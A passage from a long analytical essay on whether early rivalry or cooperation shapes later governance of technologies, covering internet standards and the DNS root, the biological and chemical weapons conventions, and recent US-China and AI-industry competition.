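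"Running code" means that a working product counts for more than a theoretical design. This settles many disputes quickly, because two programs either exchange data or don't. It also favours existing work. In one of Resnick's examples, a group accepts that a new protocol would be more elegant but chooses a clumsier one because its members have already written a lot of similar code. Resnick also complains that many IETF decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes, so even a community devoted to its founding habits had partly lost them.

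The notes are an example of conversion. They are still called Requests for Comments, but they are no longer used to request comments. Engineers now exchange early ideas by other means, and the series publishes reviewed and edited specifications. The people who ran the series could make this change easily because Crocker's rules were so loose.

### TCP/IP against OSI

The ARPANET used packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks, called packets, and sends each one separately. Engineers disagreed about how independently the packets should travel. Telephone companies and IBM preferred "virtual circuits", which first set up a path between sender and receiver, as in a telephone call. The French engineer Louis Pouzin designed "datagrams", packets that travel independently without a path set up in advance.

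An international group that included Pouzin and the American Vint Cerf spent three years agreeing on a common protocol based on datagrams. In 1975 the two men submitted it to the telephone standards committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a 2013 article by the historian Andrew Russell, reports that the committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected the protocol as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as the international group's chairman and went to work for ARPA. There he and Robert Kahn developed the TCP/IP protocols within a small community of contractors that they could control.

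Many of the others joined a new effort, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its founders wanted open standards so that smaller companies could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. OSI had far more official support than TCP/IP. Even the US Defense Department accepted advice in 1985 to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy, after August 1990, only computers that used OSI. Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) says that almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet, which they saw as non-standard American technology.

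| | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Any interested party, through national delegations | Mainly ARPA's contractors |
| How they settled disputes | Often by including both options | By rough consensus, with the funder able to step in |
| Price of the standards | Paper copies bought from ISO | Free |
| State in the mid-1980s | A reference model, with many protocols unfinished | In daily use |

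OSI's openness slowed it down. Hundreds of engineers attended its meetings, and they argued even over the words "will" and "should". The telephone companies insisted on virtual circuits and the computer engineers on datagrams, so the standard included both and became larger and more complicated. IBM's representatives skilfully played the other delegates off against one another. In a mailing-list message titled *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a former participant contrasts OSI's requirement of unanimity with rough consensus, which let the internet's engineers proceed despite a minority's objections.

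ARPA also used its power as the funder. It paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at Berkeley. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so every site that wanted to stay connected had to switch. This was a pure case of replacement, because the old protocol left no room for interpretation and contractors could not block a decision by the agency that paid them. Russell (2014) calls this approach "autocratic design" in his title, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*.

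The early switch gave TCP/IP a user base when OSI had few users. In *OSI* (2013), Noel Chiappa, an engineer who worked on the protocols, replies to Russell's magazine article. He thinks it gives too much weight to committees and too little to this head start. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that needed to connect their networks immediately. These explanations are compatible, because public money produced a free and working protocol, companies turned it into products, and each new user made it more attractive to others.

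The contest suggests that early cooperation doesn't simply produce later cooperation. OSI was the broader cooperative project, with more countries, companies and official support, but it lost to a smaller group that had one funder and few rivals taking part. Cerf had left for that smaller group because an international committee turned him down. The cooperation that lasted began in the smaller group and grew as others joined on its terms.

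By 1992 the internet was running short of addresses. The Internet Activities Board, a small group of senior engineers, favoured solving the problem with an OSI protocol, and the engineers at that summer's IETF meeting revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. In *OSI*, Dave Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being selected, and that people were angry because the board had chosen it before the community finished comparing the candidates. If he is right, the revolt is good evidence that rough consensus was a real norm, since members punished their own leaders for breaking it.

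The engineers' eventual solution, IPv6, a new version of the addressing protocol, is a case of layering. Networks run it alongside the old version because anyone who dropped the old one would lose contact with everyone who still relied on it. IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, seventeen years after engineers defined it.

### The fight over names

Computers find one another by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.com into those numbers. The root zone, a short file at the top of this system, lists where to find the records for each ending, such as .com or .fr. Whoever controls this file can add or remove endings.

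For years this power hardly mattered. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which kept the lists of names and numbers under government research contracts. A company, Network Solutions, registered names ending in .com, .org and .net under another government agreement, and in 1995 it began charging $100 for a two-year registration. By then businesses wanted memorable addresses, and trademark owners wanted to keep others from using their trademarks in them. This was drift, in that the US government's authority over the root came from contracts to support research but became authority over a worldwide commercial resource without anyone deciding that it should.

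The journalist Nick Patience reported that in May 1996 Postel suggested adding up to 150 new domain endings, spread across 50 registries. A committee that included Postel's organisation, the ITU and the UN's intellectual property agency cut the number to seven. It also proposed that a non-profit corporation in Geneva manage the new endings together with .com, .org and .net, which would become shared global resources. The Berkman Klein Center's *Timeline of Key DNS Events* records that 80 organisations signed the plan on 1 May 1997. Critics objected that it bypassed existing authorities, neglected individuals and small businesses, and concentrated power in a body outside government. The plan would have replaced American control, and it failed because the US government, which held the contracts, did not accept it.

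In late January 1998 Postel asked the operators of the root servers, the computers that answer requests for the root file, to copy it from his machine instead of from Network Solutions. According to the online recollection *Jon Postel's papers*, more than half did so. Users noticed nothing because the two machines held the same data. One operator told Network Solutions, and the matter reached Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser on internet policy, who had an angry telephone call with Postel. Postel soon reversed the change. He had attempted a conversion, in which the operators used their freedom to choose where they copied the file from to move control away from the company. They did so because they trusted him. The attempt failed because the government could still veto it.

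The government then proposed its own solution. In June 1998 a policy statement in the Federal Register (1998) invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation with a globally representative board. Postel's organisation proposed the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) on 2 October, and a letter from the Commerce Department, Burr (1998), gave the government's review on 20 October, a few days after Postel died. The department recognised ICANN in November, but changes to the root file still needed the department's approval. ICANN was therefore mostly a case of layering, in which a new organisation was placed between the engineers and a government that kept the final say. In 1999 the department told Congress that it shared the aim of protecting ICANN from "capture by a self-interested faction".

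The strong American veto explains this outcome well. It also suggests how a technology's origins can affect its governance long afterwards. Nobody in 1969 chose to give the US government control over the world's domain names, but it had paid for the research, so it already held the contracts when names became valuable.

### Objections from other governments

The UN held a World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Brazil, China, Iran and other governments objected to one country having authority over a resource that every country depended on. In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. Two months later its Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain ending for pornography, after complaints from American religious groups. Other governments also had doubts about .xxx,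 but the request made it harder to describe the American role as purely clerical.

The Tunis meeting agreed that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance, but it left ICANN and American oversight in place. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss policy but not make binding decisions. This was another case of layering. The critics could not remove the American role, and the United States could accept a forum that had no power over the root.

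In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on telephone traffic between countries. The treaty had drifted, because so much communication had moved to networks it hardly mentioned. Russia and several other states proposed extending it to internet names and addresses, then withdrew the proposal. The final text had articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in internet policy.

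The chairman gauged support for the resolution by asking delegations to raise their nameplates. When a delegate asked afterwards whether this had been a vote, the chairman said it had not. The gesture resembled humming in the IETF, but the group did not go on to answer the objections, which is what makes humming work. The conference then held a formal vote on a clause about states' access to telecommunications, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed at the conference. The 55 that did not included the United States, Britain and Japan. The attempt to extend the 1988 treaty left two treaties in effect, because the old rules still apply between countries that did not accept the new ones.

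### The end of American stewardship

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency and its partners collected internet communications. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies called for ICANN's functions to become more global. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's communities spent two years designing new safeguards, including a way for them to dismiss its board. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the government's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

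American oversight thus gave way to oversight by ICANN's own participants. The United States still had a strong veto but had decided to stop using it, so this case of replacement does not necessarily contradict the theory. In 1998 the government had said it expected to finish withdrawing by September 2000, but it finished sixteen years late. Inertia can explain some of the delay, but the government also said in 2005 that it wanted to stay. It left once staying was damaging its reputation and the alternative was another private arrangement rather than the ITU.

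The concession did not address the surveillance Snowden had revealed, because American agencies had collected data from cables and companies without using their government's control of the root file. Ending that control removed a symbol of American power, and governments could agree to this partly because so little else depended on it.

ICANN meanwhile did much of what Postel had wanted in 1996. It opened an application round in January 2012 that eventually added more than 1,200 domain endings, some of them in non-Latin scripts (ICANN, 2023).

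### The twenty-year review

The UN General Assembly held a second major review of the Tunis meeting's results in 2025. The negotiations nearly failed. Afnic, the association that manages France's .fr names, says governments challenged several dozen paragraphs of one draft and raised similar objections to a compromise version a few days before the deadline. The president of the General Assembly then stepped in, and the Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 17 December.

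The WSIS+20 review's main institutional change was to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The forum had previously depended on the UN General Assembly to renew its mandate. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that tension between state sovereignty and the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments, continued up to the adoption of the review's outcome. Many speakers were more concerned that 2.2 billion people still lacked meaningful access to the internet.

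The follow-up so far is modest. According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, the text invites UN agencies to set up an internal task force, which is to report in 2027 on ways to finance digital development. The next high-level review is due in 2035. The forum that began in 2006 as an addition to ICANN is now established alongside it, but still cannot make binding decisions.

### What the early cooperation preserved

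Technical coordination of the internet has survived well. In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian minister asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused within days, saying that it had to remain neutral and that its job was to keep the internet working. Russian and American networks still use the same DNS root and compatible protocols, although the two governments have abandoned most of their arms control agreements.

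Habits from 1969 only partly explain why countries stay in the common naming system. They also have a present interest in staying, because a country gains little from a separate system unless others join it. Staying is therefore the best choice as long as everyone else stays, as in a stag hunt where both hunters are already pursuing the stag. The early history explains why engineers and a Californian non-profit run the shared system rather than the ITU.

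Spying, by contrast, benefits a government whether or not its rivals spy on it, and engineers' habits of cooperation do not change that. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave online, but the norms are voluntary. A UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, helps governments pursue criminals but does not limit their own surveillance. Governments also disagree about the goal of regulating online content. Some regard controls as censorship while others consider them necessary for public order, and engineers cannot settle that kind of dispute by showing that their code works.

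The cooperative start also made some security problems worse, so early trust can do lasting harm of its own, as early suspicion can. The first users mostly knew one another, so they built systems that accepted information from other machines without checking it. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. Networks elsewhere accepted the announcement, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. The rules for exchanging routes had drifted, because rules that suited a small circle of colleagues had become dangerous as the network grew to include thousands of strangers. Engineers have since layered checks on top of the original systems, such as digital signatures for routes and domain names, but each check protects people only where networks adopt it.

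### Whether openness entrenched American power

Critics of the internet's institutions argue that their early habits favoured the United States, where they formed. Anyone may join an IETF working group, but taking part effectively requires fluent English, time and usually an employer willing to pay for it. American companies were the first to build businesses on protocols that American taxpayers had funded. Cisco's annual sales rose from $649 million in 1993 to $22.3 billion in 2001, according to *The Business of Internetworking*. Even after 2016, ICANN remains subject to Californian law, and American courts can order Verisign, the American company that still runs .com, to hand over a name that belongs to a foreigner. These critics say that describing the arrangement as neutral and technical protected it from governments that wanted a share in it.

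The early habits explain only part of the American advantage. The United States already had the largest computer industry in the world, and it might well have kept that lead under OSI, because IBM had so much influence over it. Some of the key ideas, including Pouzin's datagrams, came from Europe. France lost its place in their development largely through its own decisions. Officials who disliked Pouzin's attacks on the state telephone monopoly let the funding for his network gradually run out between 1975 and 1978. China later used the same free protocols to build internet companies that rivaled the American ones, while blocking many foreign competitors.

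The argument is stronger for the control of names than for the wider industry. Access to the standards was free, so companies in any country could copy a protocol, and the benefits of the early cooperation spread widely. But the naming system had only one root, which nobody could copy. The American government had paid for it and kept control of it for eighteen years after promising to give it up.

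## Early rivalry or lasting interests, tested on biological weapons

Russia and the United States still share the internet's naming system and still spy on each other, and their present interests explain this better than old habits do. The same reasoning could undermine any claim that a race damaged later cooperation. Two governments with deeply opposed aims will probably race for a new weapon, and they will probably fail to agree on limits afterwards. Their opposed aims would then cause both the race and the failure, and the race itself would have no effect on later cooperation.

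### How a harmless race can look harmful

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 pairs of rivals, half have a deep conflict of interest and half a mild one. Pairs with a deep conflict usually race hard, while those with a mild conflict seldom do. Whether or not they race hard, 80% of the pairs with a deep conflict fail to reach an agreement, compared with 20% of those with a mild one.

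| | Failures among pairs that raced hard | Failures among pairs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Deep conflict | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Mild conflict | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All pairs | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In the rows above the bottom one, racing has no effect on the risk of failure, but in the bottom row a hard race appears to double it. An observer of real governments usually sees only something like the bottom row, because the only way to measure the depth of a conflict of interest is to watch how the two sides behave.

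The choice of cases is a second problem. People study the atomic talks of 1946 and the Cuban missile crisis because they know how those episodes ended. In the example, a historian who looked only at the 50 failures would find that 34 followed a hard race, and would never see the 16 hard races that ended in agreement. Rivalries that faded attract even less attention. Few people outside the field have heard of the 1977 treaty against using environmental changes as a weapon, which governments signed before any serious race had begun. Knowing the outcome also affects how historians read the evidence, so the secrecy of 1944 looks fateful partly because the talks of 1946 failed.

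There are also too few cases for the number of possible causes. If four causes might explain why one treaty has inspectors and another doesn't, and each is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the two treaties cover only two of them.

### What would tell the explanations apart

More cases would help, but history supplies few. Some kinds of evidence are worth more than others, though, even from a single case.

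- **Interests that change while habits remain.** If two sides acquire good reasons to cooperate but keep the same officials and organisations, a long delay points to the past and a quick agreement points to interests. The British-American reversal of 1958 is a mild example.
- **Similar rivals with different early histories.** If their interests match and their records of cooperation differ, history is a likely reason. The reverse comparison is also useful: if people share a history but now have different interests, any difference in their behaviour comes from the interests.
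- **Documents showing that officials acted on past experience.** The best ones are private, and show someone choosing a policy that present circumstances did not call for. Speeches are weaker evidence because an appeal to history can justify a policy that the speaker prefers for other reasons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 offers some evidence for both explanations, early rivalry and lasting interests. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and its members have tried several times to add a way to check compliance.

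### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in the 1920s and the United States during the Second World War, both in secret.

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers considered germs slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons that summer. Under its draft, a government that believed it had been attacked with such weapons could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The Soviet Union at first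 insisted on dealing with chemical weapons in the same treaty, then gave way in March 1971. That August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, which left out the Secretary-General's investigations.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, allows a member that suspects a breach to consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. No member used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the council to investigate. Two council members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained.

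Interests explain most of this. Soviet governments refused foreign inspectors for nearly every kind of weapon. Western officials doubted that inspectors could find much, because a biological weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory. Washington had also just judged biological weapons not worth having, so it saw little danger in being cheated. The Soviet refusal may have been either a habit or a fresh judgement that secrecy still served Soviet interests, and the negotiations of 1971 do not show which.

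### The programme that grew after signature

The Soviet leadership expanded its programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to work alongside the army's own laboratories. Together they eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade.

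The outside world learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five international security agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat this failure to detect the programme as a sign that the convention relied too much on governments' own reports.

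A government has an obvious reason to cheat if it expects no inspectors and its rival has publicly disarmed. The military analyst Paul Scharre argues, in a passage from *Army of None* reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, that fear of retaliation in kind does more than a treaty to deter governments from breaking a ban. After 1969 the United States could no longer retaliate in kind, although it still had nuclear weapons. Soviet molecular biologists also had a reason to join the weapons work, because Stalin's government had crippled genetics and the armed forces were willing to pay to rebuild it. The restraint that Western biologists were adopting in the same years did not influence Soviet biologists, whose government paid them to work in secret.

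Habit may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation, saw that the old production buildings were derelict, and changed his mind. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the American programme continued. If he is right, a belief formed during the competition lasted for two decades after it stopped being true, and he dropped it within days of seeing the sites. This fits the laboratory finding that old habits fade when people see results, which secrecy had kept Soviet officials from doing. But the belief also suited anyone whose career depended on the Soviet programme, and Alibek had reason to present his younger self as sincere.

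### Which laboratories opened

Pasechnik's information led to the first real attempt at inspection. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and the Soviet delegation that included Alibek made the return visit that December. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to each other's non-military biological sites and to work out rules for visiting military ones.

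The visits lasted until 1994. Western visitors to Russia saw plants far larger than their stated purposes required and heard explanations they did not believe. Russian visitors toured sites including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and treated ordinary industrial equipment as suspicious. The three governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories. Talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia has kept its main military biological institutes closed to foreign inspectors.

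These years come close to the first test. The new Russian government wanted Western money and goodwill, and its nuclear weapons laboratories were starting to work with American ones. Yet the military biologists, under many of the same commanders, went on behaving as the Soviet army had. This is good evidence that something from the competition persisted, though not necessarily a habit. Russia's nuclear weapons were legal and publicly known, but an officer who admitted visitors to a biological institute would have exposed twenty years of treaty violations, and possibly work that was still going on.

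The common-cause objection depends on the assumption that interests come first and the race follows from them. In this case, cheating during the competition gave officials a new interest in concealment, which later hindered cooperation. The early competition therefore affected later cooperation by changing officials' interests.

The habit of secrecy alone was evidently not strong enough to keep former Soviet biological weapons laboratories closed, since some opened up when they had a new government or needed money. When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan inherited Biopreparat's large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk and many of its staff. The Kazakh government admitted American visitors in 1995 and later accepted American money to dismantle the plant. Inside Russia, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia was short of funds, and it took Western research grants and received foreign scientists.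 Staff at both sites had the same training in secrecy as their former colleagues. Kazakhstan had an easier choice than Russia, however, because its government had never run the programme and had no violations of its own to hide.

### The protocol of 2001

Meanwhile, the convention's members had begun negotiating a general system of checks. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had circulated a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new international organisation would have made routine visits to some of these, and a member could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach.

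On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not accept the draft, even with amendments. He argued that it would not detect cheating, that it would put national security and commercial secrets at risk, and that it could weaken export controls. Wasil and colleagues emphasise the concern about proprietary information. A drug company's most valuable knowledge may be a particular microbe strain and how to grow it, and a visitor might learn a good deal about both. The government also had secrets. That September the *New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study how it worked. Declaring such work would have been awkward even if the work was legal.

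None of these objections depends on memories of the Cold War. Sceptics and supporters argued most about a more recent experience, the UN inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors had extraordinary powers, but the Iraqi government did not admit to making biological weapons until July 1995. By then the inspectors had traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals could not have used nearly that much. Sceptics concluded that short, polite visits would find nothing, while supporters concluded that inspectors who follow the paperwork can expose a hidden programme.

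Britain's position is the best evidence about the role played by memories of Soviet cheating. Britain had questioned Pasechnik, taken part in the same visits to Russia and seen the same evasions, and it had a large drug industry, but it supported the protocol. Because the two governments knew nearly the same things about Soviet cheating, that knowledge cannot by itself explain the American refusal. The United States differed in having a much larger programme of secret defensive research and a new administration that distrusted multilateral treaties in general.

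Other countries' demands also stood in the way of an agreement. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to limit export controls, and Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that others thought would create loopholes. The talks might have failed even if the United States had accepted the text. Because it rejected the text first, the other governments never had to show what they would have accepted.

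### The working group set up in 2022

In December 2001 the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but the members never formally cancelled it. When they set up a new working group in 2022, they wrote that their decision did not "supersede, supplant or change" the old mandate (quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Some governments had evidently not given up on the earlier negotiation. American policy had softened by then. In 2021 the United States proposed a group to look at measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events, a series of reports on the convention's meetings by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

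The 2022 group covers seven topics, from scientific advice to verification, and decides by consensus. Its members hoped to finish before the end of 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December session closed without a final report. They added another session in February 2026.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by then the members agreed that the convention's 2027 review conference would create another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. They are therefore close to agreeing on more talks, five years after setting up the present ones, and nobody is yet negotiating a system of inspection. The members also disagreed about the scope of the new talks. The United States wanted to limit them to the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while others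 wanted to include more of the convention, in some cases its promise of cooperation in peaceful biology.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) follows the August session day by day. American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding", which had been in the mandate since 2022. India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Small groups then settled most of the wording on what the new talks would discuss, and by the end of the session delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. No government is committed to any of it unless all accept the complete text.

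The remaining disputes do not follow Cold War lines very closely. The hardest one concerns trade. Countries that import biological equipment want to challenge refusals to sell it, while exporters want to keep control of those decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes controls on these transfers as deeply contested. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, which looks like an old alignment. But on some points, such as who may contribute to a fund for poorer members, the United States stood alone, and once it and Iran both asked for more time to consider the same proposal. A Russian proposal that governments report on military laboratories they run abroad continues Russia's accusations against the United States.

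On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports. According to a United Nations transcript, he also said that few people in the room had been there in 2022. Diplomats change posts every few years, so negotiations lose experienced people whether or not their governments get on. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

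### The same rivals, with inspectors

In January 1993 governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature. The United States and Russia both joined and accepted inspection on their own territory. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under observation. The OPCW, an organisation with 193 member states, enforces the treaty. According to Wasil and colleagues, it routinely inspects chemical plants, investigates alleged violations, and can carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member accuses another. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and finished in 2023.

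Inspections have not guaranteed that members comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the other members suspended some of its rights. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Still, inspectors watched the destruction of two huge arsenals, and no one has done anything comparable for biological weapons.

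If longer or harsher competition always reduced later cooperation, the chemical weapons treaty should be weaker than the biological weapons treaty. Armies used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War, and both superpowers built large stocks during the Cold War. The competition in biological weapons was smaller, and no country used them on a comparable scale. But it was also more secret, so a defender of the argument could reply that secrecy does more lasting damage to cooperation than the size of the competition does.

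Four causes might explain why only one treaty has inspectors.

| Candidate cause | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of checking | Small cultures that grow quickly, in equipment also used for medicine | Tonnes of material, known ingredients, stocks to count |
| Industry | American drug companies resisted routine visits | Chemical companies helped to design inspections |
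| Timing | Ban in 1972, inspection proposed in the 1990s | Ban and inspection in a single bargain |
| Memory of Soviet cheating | Strong | Also strong |

**Ease of checking** would differ between chemical and biological weapons even if countries had never raced to develop them. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in war weighs many tonnes, and inspectors can count it. A gram of bacteria that doubled every hour with unlimited food would weigh about a tonne after twenty hours, so a government can be able to make a stockpile without keeping one. Both treaties ban the materials they cover unless a country holds them for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and amounts, so the legal definition is not what makes biological weapons harder to check.

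Even imperfect inspections may deter cheating. If visits had a 10% chance each year of exposing a hidden programme, and the years were independent, they would have a 65% chance of exposing it within ten years. The real chance would probably be lower, because a disguise that fools inspectors once is likely to fool them again. Still, technical difficulty is a more convincing reason for weaker inspection in biology than for no inspection at all.

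**Industry's position** fits the outcomes closely. Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used in the 1980s, and chemical companies wanted to repair their reputation. The chemical weapons treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, so a company based in a non-member state would lose customers. Drug companies had no such scandal and feared that a visit could cause one. The Russian visits of 1994 strengthened that fear, so a failed attempt at cooperation may have hardened their attitude more than the original competition did.

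The end of the Cold War cannot explain why the chemical treaty succeeded and the biological protocol failed, because both were decided after Soviet leaders had accepted inspectors, as they did in the INF Treaty of 1987. The order of events is a better explanation. A government that rejected inspection in 1992 would have been left with no ban on possessing chemical weapons, whereas in 2001 the United States could reject the protocol and still have the 1972 ban on biological weapons. That weak treaty had made it easier to refuse a stronger one. This path dependence supports Rabitz's worry about weak early rules, but it came from an early agreement rather than an early race.

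**Memory of Soviet cheating** explains the least. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors complained privately in Moscow about the programme that Pasechnik had revealed. Less than three weeks later, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. That agreement never took effect, but the global treaty soon replaced it. In 1992 a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, disclosed that his country had been secretly developing new nerve agents during the negotiations. The US Senate still approved the chemical treaty in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Past cheating may even have made inspection more attractive where inspectors had a fair chance of catching further violations, and made it seem futile where they did not. If so, memory of cheating mattered only in combination with how easy violations were to detect,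 but two treaties are too few to show this.

### The argument in steps

The claim that early competition reduces later cooperation can be set out as follows:

1. Rivals who compete over a technology before they share rules for it come away with distrust, habits of secrecy and organisations built for winning.
2. Some of these last after the rivals' interests have turned towards agreement.
3. While they last, they prevent or weaken agreements that those interests would otherwise have produced.
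4. What the rivals learn by competing does not make up for this loss.
5. Therefore, if interests and power are the same, harder early competition leads to less cooperation later.

The history of biological weapons supports the first premise. The Soviet Union built an enormous secret organisation, and its officials still suspected the Americans long after Nixon had closed the American programme. All of this is compatible with the common-cause objection, because the premise leaves open whether the distrust had any effect of its own.

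The evidence partly supports the second premise. Russia's military laboratories stayed closed after the government's interests had changed, but the plant in Kazakhstan and the institute in Siberia opened within a few years. The military laboratories seem to have stayed closed because they had a budget, a chain of command and something to hide.

The common-cause objection applies to the third premise, which the comparison weakens. The same rivals, with the same reasons for distrust, accepted inspectors for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. That difference corresponds more closely to ease of checking and industry's interests than to any lasting effect of the race. But the comparison cannot refute the premise, because both treaties share the same history of Soviet-American hostility, and a harm that affected both would not show up as a difference between them. With less distrust,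 the two governments might have banned chemical weapons in 1972 as well, instead of twenty years later. Testing that possibility would require a different pair of rivals with similar interests and a less hostile past.

The comparison does not affect the fourth premise. Negotiators of the chemical treaty could draw on practices from nuclear arms control, and Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled the OPCW on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some experience from one competition therefore helped to regulate another. Nobody has found a way to weigh that gain against the damage done by twenty years of secret work on biological weapons.

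## Competition and cooperation among AI developers and governments

Nobody knows yet whether the United States and China will agree on rules for artificial intelligence (AI), or whether the companies that build it will. Observers can therefore record the competition's effects now, before hindsight makes some of them seem decisive. But we can't tell whether practices that are only a few months old will last, so for now we can only ask what would keep them going.

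### Open rules and closed ones

Much about the governance of AI is still undecided. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for dangerous incidents. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

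Under Capoccia and Kelemen's rule, an option was open only if the people in charge discussed it and narrowly rejected it. Slowing down AI development meets only the first condition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, agreed. President Trump did not come close to agreeing, and vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A slower pace was thus about as open an option as Bohr's 1944 proposal, which prominent people supported but Roosevelt and Churchill dismissed.

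Companies, chips and security policy also limit the choices governments now have. The most advanced AI chip that China can buy from the United States is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the controls may reinforce themselves, because each restriction gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, and the more they make, the less Washington could gain by offering to relax the restrictions.

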